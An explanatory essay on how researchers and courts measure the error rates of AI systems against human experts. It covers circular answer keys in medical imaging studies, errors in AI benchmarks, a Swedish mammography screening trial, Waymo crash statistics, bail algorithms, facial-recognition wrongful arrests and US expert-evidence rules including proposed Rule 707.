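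The same experts can label the same case differently. In Olayinka's breast-cancer data, almost a fifth of the judgements changed after the readers began to see another algorithm's suggestions, but the suggestions may not have been the cause. Readers always worked unaided first, so they had more experience by the second round, and some would probably have changed their minds anyway. A third set of judgements, made by the same readers working unaided again, would have shown how much they vary without suggestions.

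Readers agreed with the AI about 55% of the time on average. Working unaided, they agreed with 87% of the AI's positive decisions but only 19% of its negative ones. They therefore gave a positive answer at 81% of the points where the AI gave a negative one, nearly as often as where it gave a positive one, so the AI's decision did little to predict a reader's. The data came from only five patients, and the estimated agreement between the AI and a new unaided reader ranged from 50% to 65% depending on which patient was left out.

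### Contestants who help to set the answers

In some studies, the AI or its human competitors help decide which answers are correct. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, tested SignalRAY, a program that reads pet X-rays, against 11 veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of images from dogs and cats. On average, five or six radiologists reported on each set. A finding counted as abnormal if at least half of the observers called it abnormal, and the program was one of the observers.

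Suppose two of five radiologists call a finding abnormal, three call it normal, and the program's label counts as a sixth vote. If the program labels the finding abnormal, the vote is tied, and a tie counts as abnormal. If it labels the finding normal, the majority is normal. Either label is therefore scored as correct. In a commentary, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) call this circular and note that no surgery, tissue or follow-up confirmed any of the answers.

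But each radiologist also voted, and so had the same advantage. The rule probably inflated the accuracy of both the program and the radiologists, so the absolute figures are less trustworthy than the comparison between them.

A different weakness of that comparison is that accuracy depended mostly on recognising normal findings, which made up 84% of the total. The program came second with 90.2% accuracy, behind the best radiologist at 91.0%, and Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that it performs almost as well. It recognised normal findings very well but detected only 69% of the abnormal ones, and ten of the 11 radiologists detected more. If the two groups of findings are given equal weight, the program falls from second place to eleventh out of 12.

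Joslyn and colleagues add that the scoring may have penalised radiologists for their normal habits. The radiologists wrote free-text reports, and the researchers assumed that any radiologist who didn't mention a finding reported by others considered it normal. A radiologist who left out a trivial abnormality, as many do in practice, could therefore appear to have missed it.

In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) gave the human side even more control. They compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers from their own laboratory on 20 cases or prompts, including finding malware in computer memory and deciding whether a video was fake. The researchers analysed the evidence and checked ChatGPT's answers, and the study treated any departure from their interpretation as an AI error. Sudhakaran and Kshetri didn't measure the researchers' accuracy, and although they say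 they quantified the errors, they give no error rate for either side.

Some of the investigators' criticisms are convincing without an answer key. When they asked ChatGPT to identify an attacker from an email's header, it made confident claims based on details that a sender can forge. The investigators said that the header alone couldn't identify anyone. For other tasks, the study could have measured the accuracy of both ChatGPT and the investigators. The malware test used ten clean and ten infected copies of computer memory. The laboratory could have asked ChatGPT and investigators who hadn't been told which copies were infected to sort them, then counted the mistakes.

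### Exam questions with wrong answers

Many tests of general AI models also depend on experts' answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions, with answers supplied by the specialists who wrote them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. It used human reviewers and AI to check them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's own reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

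The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives lower estimates of expert disagreement: 15.4% for the public questions and about 18% for those in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count as a disagreement. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty.

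The benchmark includes only questions that leading AI models had failed. This probably raised the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model will usually fail such a question. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950 and never match a wrong official answer, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

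Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, later tried to repair the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions raised the overall scores of the AI models the team tested by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43%. On questions whose wording or official answer had changed, its score rose from 14% to 52%.

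The revision broke one tie but otherwise did not change the order of the seven models for which Zhai and colleagues list scores. In this case, the faulty answers did little harm to the comparison between models but made all of them look less capable. A specialist who took the original exam for comparison would have lost marks for the same reason.

AI models took part in the repairs, which could have exaggerated the gains. Several models attempted each question eight times, and strong disagreement with the official answer helped flag the question for review. Models also proposed corrections, though human experts made the final decisions. If a model's confident but mistaken answer persuaded the experts, models that make the same mistake would score higher on the new answer key. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, two of which were among those tested. The team could check how much the models'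 involvement matters by asking experts who haven't seen any AI answers to repair a random sample of the questions.

HealthBench tests AI models' answers to health questions, and doctors have judged whether such answers meet particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two judges, so a majority vote could not have settled a disagreement between them.

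### Which remedies remove shared errors

Adding experts to a panel reduces the errors they make independently. Suppose 60 of 100 diseased teeth look normal on an X-ray, and each reader finds 70% of the other 40. One reader finds 28 diseased teeth, and a majority vote of three independent readers finds about 31. A panel of any size would find at most 40. Recruiting readers from ten hospitals wouldn't raise that limit if they all used the same X-rays.

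A panel can also produce an answer key when its members agree only weakly. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts classified 85 exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. All three agreed on 11 questions, two agreed on 57, and all three gave different answers on 17. A reader who saw only the majority answers could not tell how weak the agreement was.

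In adjudication, another expert decides between conflicting answers or the original experts discuss the case. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer. Experts agreed outright on 326 of 500 items, adjudication settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31. About three-quarters of the adjudicated disagreements were between equivalent answers or made no clinical difference, and 8% were clinically significant.

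Adjudication there stopped the AI from losing marks for harmless differences in wording. But adjudicators normally see only the cases on which experts disagree, so any mistake the experts shared on the 326 agreed items would have stayed in the answer key. Leaving out items the experts couldn't answer also made the test easier than clinical work, where doctors still have to treat such patients.

Evaluators can learn more from adjudicated labels if they keep a record of the experts' original disagreements. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts disagreed on 63 of the 150 posts in the test set before the researchers settled on final labels. The AI model Gemini 3 Flash's answers differed from those labels on 46% of the disputed posts and 26% of the others. Some of its answers on the disputed posts may have been reasonable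 readings, but that explanation is less plausible for the 26%. On a larger set of posts, one expert matched the final labels 77% of the time and the other 83%. These figures are a generous human baseline because the experts' own opinions helped determine the labels.

Rescoring the same answers under several keys shows whether a conclusion depends on who supplied the key. In *HERA* (2026), a test of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, two experts graded 212 items taken from the agent's claims. One judged 24 items impossible to verify and the other judged 51 so, but only eight items were on both lists. The experts therefore disagreed about which items they could grade, as well as about the grades. A result that holds under every key is less likely to be a quirk of one expert, but it could still be wrong if the experts share a misconception.

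To remove errors that the AI and the experts share, researchers need evidence that neither relied on. For dental X-rays, cone-beam CT supplies much of this evidence, but some shared errors remain because both techniques can miss very small areas of damage. Tissue samples would be better still, but dentists can't remove bone from healthy-looking jaws to test an AI. In forensic science, researchers can create independent evidence by firing bullets from known guns.

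Examining tissue doesn't settle every question either. The readers in Olayinka's data were already looking at slides of breast tissue, and they disagreed about what the slides showed. For such tasks, independent evidence would have to come from a different laboratory test or from what later happened to the patient.

Checking a reading against what happens later can also give the wrong answer. A tooth that looks healthy today may become infected next year, making a correct reading look like a miss, and treatment can remove a disease before anyone confirms it. Two of the eight dental studies with independent answers labelled X-rays by the result of treatment three or nine years later. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that these studies tested whether AI can predict treatment outcomes, not whether it can detect existing disease. Randomised trials need no answer key because they compare patient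 outcomes with and without the AI.

Researchers need independent evidence for only some cases, but they have to choose those cases properly. Dentists usually order further scans when something already looks wrong, so ordinary records would include few such scans of teeth that both the AI and the reader had wrongly called healthy. Suppose both call 900 of 1,000 teeth healthy. Without further scans, the researchers can't estimate how many of the 900 are diseased. If they scan a random 90 and find disease in six, they can estimate that both missed about 60 diseased teeth, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 125.

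Alkhattab and Bokhary found that the main reporting guidelines for medical AI require researchers to report how they obtained the answer key and who supplied it, but not whether it came from information that the AI hadn't used. A study can therefore follow every rule and still score the AI against an expert's reading of the same X-ray that the AI analyzed. They want the guidelines to add this requirement. They also recommend that researchers without independent evidence report "concordance" with expert readings instead of detection of disease, so that a dentist who sees a sensitivity of 90% knows that the AI found 90% of what other dentists saw.

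## Comparisons based on outcomes in real use

A hospital can find out whether AI improves its work without knowing how often its doctors are wrong. It randomly assigns patients to the existing practice or to one that uses AI, and later counts what happened to each group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in how many people are ill and in how hard their cases are, so a difference too large for chance must come from the practice. Nobody has to decide which reading of a scan was correct. Even errors that the AI and the doctors share, which an expert answer key would hide, can be discovered when the patients become ill.

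### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in this way on more than 100,000 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could see the AI's results as they read.

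The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), focuses on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The table combines its results with the trial's earlier detection results.

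| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers at screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. The reading rule would produce about that reduction. If one mammogram in ten scores 10 and is read twice and the rest are read once, radiologists make 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

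The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and with so few cases the true effect could range from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than a preset margin, and it wasn't. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

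The trial doesn't establish the radiologists' error rate either. Its sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. This calculation leaves out cancers that nobody has diagnosed yet. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other.

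Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. Some women in the second group may have had cancers that the radiologists missed and that hadn't yet caused symptoms. If that explains the whole gap, the two radiologists' sensitivity was about 63% (5.0 / 7.95), not 73.8%. Alternatively, some of the extra cancers in the AI group might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the women who had them.

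*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a small cancer that hasn't spread might never have caused trouble. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence. If the AI only found cancers earlier, the group screened without AI should catch up as its missed cancers grow.

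MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, so its results describe the AI and the radiologists together. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, and two read every mammogram in the other group, so the trial can't show how the AI or a single radiologist would do alone. The gain might come from drawing radiologists' attention to suspicious areas, or from using second readings where they are most likely to help.

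Other studies give some idea of how single readers perform. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used 257,671 Danish mammograms and two years of follow-up. The first radiologist alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, compared with 73.9% for two radiologists with a third opinion when they disagreed. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI and the first radiologist had almost the same sensitivity, 68.3% and 68.6%, when the researchers set the AI's threshold to give equal specificity.

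In these two studies, however, the radiologists had decided which women to call back for further tests. If the AI flags a slow-growing cancer that the radiologists overlooked, and the cancer causes no symptoms for two years, the study will count the AI's correct answer as a false alarm. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI and two radiologists read the same mammograms as the women came for screening. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

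### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Researchers compare how often driverless taxis and human drivers crash per mile, since nobody has randomly assigned car journeys to one or the other. The human crash rate must come from roads and conditions like those the taxis face. Waymo, a company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has supplied most of the data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, or about 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4 for people.

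The result depends heavily on which crashes count. Drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a certain value, often $1,000, and many don't report even these crashes. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Until 2025, federal rules required driverless car companies to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

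IIHS therefore reviewed 736 crashes reported by Waymo and other companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the company would have had roughly 300 before this filtering, or about 6 per million miles. Comparing that unfiltered rate with police records would make Waymo's cars appear to crash about 50% more often than people.

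These judgements could be wrong, but only very large errors would reverse the result. Waymo would need about 200 reportable crashes, three times as many as IIHS counted, to equal the human rate. Counting unreported human crashes would increase Waymo's advantage. If police records miss a third of people's injury crashes but Waymo reports all of its own, the true human rate is 1.5 times the recorded one, and Waymo's injury crash rate is about 87% below the human rate instead of 81%.

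Road type matters because motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and five on streets, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of three. A driverless taxi that uses only streets and has three crashes per million miles would look no safer than people, although it crashes 40% less often than they do on streets. Waymo's taxis drove mostly on ordinary streets during the IIHS study, so a benchmark that includes motorways would tend to understate their safety.

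Location can matter just as much. Waymo's website gives a human benchmark of 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company that did most of its driving in San Francisco would look much worse than it should if it were compared with the average for the two cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) notes that differences in which crashes count as reportable to the police may explain the San Francisco figure.

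Researchers can reduce the reporting problem by counting only severe crashes, which people are less able to hide. Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. But severe crashes are rare, so the estimates are less precise. Comparing death rates would take far more driving, because US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, and we would expect less than one death in 56.7 million miles even with human drivers.

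Streetsblog's headline makes a different objection, that human drivers set too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers covered 10% of the miles but had 55% of the crashes, the other drivers would have about two crashes per million miles, compared with four for all drivers, and Waymo's advantage over them would be 36%, not 68%. The smaller figure would be more relevant to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi with a sober, attentive driver, and the larger one to a city that expects driverless taxis to replace a cross-section of ordinary driving.

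The comparison is also possible only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and no other company publishes this figure, so nobody can calculate the same rates for Waymo's competitors. Because the journeys were not randomly assigned, differences in weather, time of day or the age of the cars could explain part of the 68% gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, but nobody has measured how much they contribute.

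### Outcomes that human decisions hide

People can observe a crash whether a human or an AI system is driving. In other fields, a human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or keep them in jail, and the court finds out whether the defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose judges release 740 of 1,000 defendants, and 111 (15%) fail to return to court. An algorithm would also release 740, including 600 of the people the judges released. Of those 600, 60 failed to return. The judges jailed the other 140, so we don't know how many of them would have returned. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 60 to 200 failures, or 8% to 27% of the people it would release, which could be much better or much worse than the judges' rate.

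Judges see things that defendants' records leave out, such as whether relatives came to court or how the defendant answered questions. If judges use this information well, the defendants they jail are riskier than released defendants with similar records. Researchers who assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones will then overestimate how well the algorithm performs.

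Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using several years of arrests in New York City. Part of their solution relies on some judges releasing more people than others, although the court assigns cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to return, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 fail to return. The researchers' method has the algorithm choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. If seven of those ten are among the 18 who failed to return, that leaves 11 failures among the remaining 80, compared with 14 among the strict judge's 80.

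Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm chose better than the strict judges. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to return. In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could either reduce failures to return by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to return. The simulation is less certain than the comparison between judges because it has to estimate outcomes for people who were in jail.

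The comparison between judges has limits too. The algorithm chooses only among people whom a lenient judge has already released, so its results depend partly on that judge's screening. The method also can't test whether the algorithm would be right to release someone whom even lenient judges jail. And a judge who releases a risky defendant may have judged the risk correctly but thought jail would be too harsh for someone with young children.

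Later work tried to separate mistakes from differences in aims. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looked for decisions that no consistent preference could explain, even if judges had useful information missing from the records. He concluded that at least 20% of the New York judges he studied made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to return to court. This figure is the share of judges who made such mistakes, not how often they made them.

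Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the rest did better. Comparing only averages would hide that some judges have useful information the algorithm lacks.

A randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to algorithms. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. The score didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have been worse. The score was a simple points system and the court was different, so this doesn't contradict the New York results. Randomisation let the researchers compare the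 judge's decisions with and without the score, but some outcomes were still hidden, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits for the score alone.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

Wrongful arrests show that a face search can lead to serious harm, but not how often this happens. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he hadn't committed. According to Argueta and colleagues, a search of 49 million photographs had produced 243 candidates, and an examiner had chosen the one the software ranked ninth. Police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup, and someone picked it. The ACLU of Minnesota says the police obtained the arrest warrant using only the false match and the lineup.

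Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, describes what appears to be the same case, in which the "witness" was a security guard who had never seen the crime. If it is the same case, the lineup didn't test a memory of the thief, and the mistake isn't evidence of how accurate real eyewitnesses are.

The software's contribution is also hard to score. It ranked eight photographs above Williams's in a long list of candidates, nearly all of whom had to be innocent. If police set a program to return a list after every search, it will return innocent people even when it works as intended. The examiner made a clearer mistake by choosing the wrong candidate as a lead. But one such mistake doesn't show how often examiners make them, just as the Mayfield case doesn't give an error rate for fingerprint examiners.

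*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (American Civil Liberties Union, 2026) counted 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after false matches. An earlier count by the same organisation was seven. The rise could mean that the searches are getting less accurate, that police are making more of them, or that more cases are coming to light.

The count is almost certainly too low. The ACLU's list of states where such arrests had happened didn't include Kentucky, but ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a man's arrest there in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he hadn't been at the bank where the crime took place. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026) says one legal aid organisation in New York City has seen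 seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. An innocent person without an alibi may never appear in any count, especially if they plead guilty.

Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not show how often the software, the examiners and the witnesses each made mistakes. Suppose police search for 1,000 culprits who aren't in the database. If examiners wrongly choose a lead in 30% of the searches and witnesses confirm 20% of those leads, 60 innocent people face arrest. The number is also 60 if examiners choose a lead in 60% of the searches and witnesses confirm 10% of those leads.

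Police also decide whether to make an arrest, and their other evidence can prevent one. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, while looking for a man who was 5 feet 6 inches. In Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon over an incident more than 300 miles from his home, although a restaurant employee had said that the culprit was a regular customer. If officers had acted on these facts, neither man would have entered the count, even though the face searches would have been just as wrong.

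To calculate error rates, police would have to record every search, the examiner's choice and the witness's answer, then establish who committed the crime in a random sample of cases. They could also submit blind test images of known people, as Houston's laboratory does with bullets. But the New York watchdog report found gaps in the police department's records, so even counting the unsuccessful searches may be hard.

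Detroit's rules now forbid arrests based only on a face search and an eyewitness identification. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the city's police also run fewer face searches than before. Both changes should reduce wrongful arrests, even if the software, the examiners and the witnesses make mistakes at the same rates as when Williams was arrested.

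## What courts require of human and machine experts

When a false match leads to a trial, a judge has to decide whether the jury may hear it. US federal courts and most state courts assess expert evidence using a test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The Court told judges to consider whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its "known or potential rate of error" is, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

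The Court called this inquiry flexible and didn't say how low an error rate must be. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the test to experts who rely mainly on experience, but let judges choose which factors suit the case. A judge can therefore admit testimony from an examiner whose error rate nobody has measured. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld fingerprint evidence after an FBI examiner had testified that the error rate for fingerprint comparison was essentially zero. Researchers published the first large test of that claim in 2011.

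### Rule 702 and firearms examiners

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts or data, that it come from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two requirements resemble PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied.

Since December 2023, Rule 702 has stated that whoever offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements. Before then, many courts had left doubts about these requirements for the jury to weigh, according to Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The judge must think it more likely than not that the method is reliable, so an examiner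 doesn't pass just by being right 51% of the time. The rule doesn't define how accurate a reliable method must be.

In its note to the amendment, the committee advised judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate "where possible". It also warned examiners who use subjective methods against claiming absolute certainty. A judge may still admit an examiner's testimony if no estimate exists.

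Courts have drawn different conclusions about firearms examiners from similar evidence. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a local judge in Washington, DC, let an examiner say only that a gun couldn't be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *United States v. Harris* (2020), a federal judge in the same city allowed an identification, as long as the examiner followed the Justice Department's limits on claims of certainty. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court voted four to three to order a new trial for a man convicted of murder after an examiner had testified without qualification that bullets came from his gun. The majority would have allowed testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with the gun.

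Cautious wording can leave a jury with little information. Suppose examiners say "cannot be excluded" for both identifications and inconclusive answers. The FBI–Ames examiners could have said it about 97% of matching bullet sets and 66% of non-matching ones, so it should raise the odds of a match by a factor of only about 1.5. An identification is much stronger evidence, but the jury wouldn't know the examiner had made one.

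### PCAST and the Justice Department

PCAST held that an examiner's claim that two samples are similar has no scientific meaning without a measured error rate, and that training and experience can't replace the measurement. In 2016 it found only one properly designed black-box study of firearms examiners. It wanted more than one, so it concluded that the method fell short of foundational validity. If courts admitted the evidence anyway, PCAST wanted them to hear that the study's false positive rate was 1 in 66, excluding inconclusive answers, and that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

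The Justice Department, which employs examiners and relies on them in prosecutions, published its reply in January 2021. It argued that pattern comparison does not belong to metrology, the science of measurement, because examiners judge visible features and don't measure a quantity. It denied that a method must meet all of PCAST's design criteria to count as validated, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. It also argued that no single error rate applies to every examiner, laboratory and case.

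The point about metrology doesn't rebut PCAST, because identifying the wrong gun is an error that researchers can count, whether or not the examiner measured anything. The point about varying error rates is much stronger, since firearms studies have found large differences between examiners and between guns. But that variation is a reason to test examiners on evidence like that in the case, and it doesn't give a judge an error rate to use in the meantime.

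PCAST and the department also had different aims. PCAST described what would show scientifically that a method works, and it left admissibility to the courts. The department is right that *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire* don't require black-box studies. Because a court can admit an examiner's testimony without such studies, admission is weak evidence that the examiner is accurate, and a developer shouldn't treat it as a validated human baseline.

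### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on software. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the software's output without an expert, for example through someone who ran a face search but doesn't know how the program works. Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to cover such evidence.

The proposal published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a witness offering the same conclusion would have to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee's example was an AI diagnostic report offered to show that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting.

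The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Association for Justice argued that the rule could make routine evidence such as surveillance footage harder to admit. Other critics thought the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), by contrast, raises the concern that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence.

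Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the draft, answered a similar objection, that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she wrote, "On the contrary, the status quo already allows this."

The Justice Department preferred no Rule 707, saying that the problem hadn't yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert. A witness in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence offered this way. Both could be right, because a search of published decisions misses evidence that no judge wrote about.

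Owens suggested how to decide when software needs an expert. Software that simply copies a phone's contents may not need one, but an AI tool that uses those contents to infer who was working with whom is doing an expert's job.

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee favoured a redraft that covered only "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for instruments and required parties to give notice before offering AI evidence. Ordinarily, an expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The committee had also considered requiring an expert in every case, either only to satisfy the judge or also to face cross-examination at trial.

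The draft note to the new version advises judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opposing side can access it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, judges should usually exclude those results. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show from validation studies that it rarely errs.

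The committee unanimously chose to discuss this version with AI specialists and trial lawyers in the autumn, together with a separate draft rule on deepfakes. It didn't send this version out for comment. At its meeting on 3 and 4 June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, left Rule 707 for further study.

The autumn meeting was scheduled for 15 October in Boston, according to Govly (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a letter from a group that campaigns on court rules, says the meeting's purpose is to decide whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

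Rule 707 is therefore still a draft, and the new version would need another round of public comment. Furman said in May that the deepfake rule couldn't take effect before December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. On the same timetable, if the committee published Rule 707 in summer 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend it to what an AI told them. Existing hearsay law would then determine which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee considered hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process.

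### An algorithm in place of an examiner

Suppose a laboratory wants to offer a bullet-comparison algorithm's conclusion in place of an examiner's. In a test on 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns, the algorithm wrongly declared 20 matches, so its estimated false positive rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Nobody has tested the examiner, so the examiner's false positive rate is unknown.

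Few laboratories would be keen to make this change. *Implementation of Algorithms in Pattern & Impression Evidence* (2021), by the forensic scientists Henry Swofford and Christophe Champod, describes reactions among practitioners ranging from passive scepticism to outright opposition. Many consider their training and experience a sufficient basis for their conclusions. The paper also discusses research on how people react to algorithms, and the difficulty of defending an algorithm in American courts. Swofford had earlier helped develop statistical software for fingerprint comparison at a US Army laboratory, so he wasn't a neutral observer of the resistance to such tools.

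The 2% figure gives practitioners another reason to resist. A defence lawyer can ask about the algorithm's 20 false matches but has no such figure for the examiner. A laboratory worried about cross-examination might keep the examiner even if she makes more mistakes.

Some scholars think people judge machines too harshly. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics expect better explanations from algorithms than people can give. On the related question of safety, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of the research organisation RAND estimate in *The Enemy of Good* that allowing driverless cars on the road once they are moderately safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

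Kalra and Groves's argument needs a measured human baseline. Crash records provide one for drivers, but the laboratory has none for its examiner. If her false positive rate is 0.5%, the algorithm will make four times as many false matches as she would, but if her rate is 8%, it will make only a quarter as many. The judge can't tell whether the algorithm would make more false matches or fewer, so "better than current practice" can't justify replacing her.

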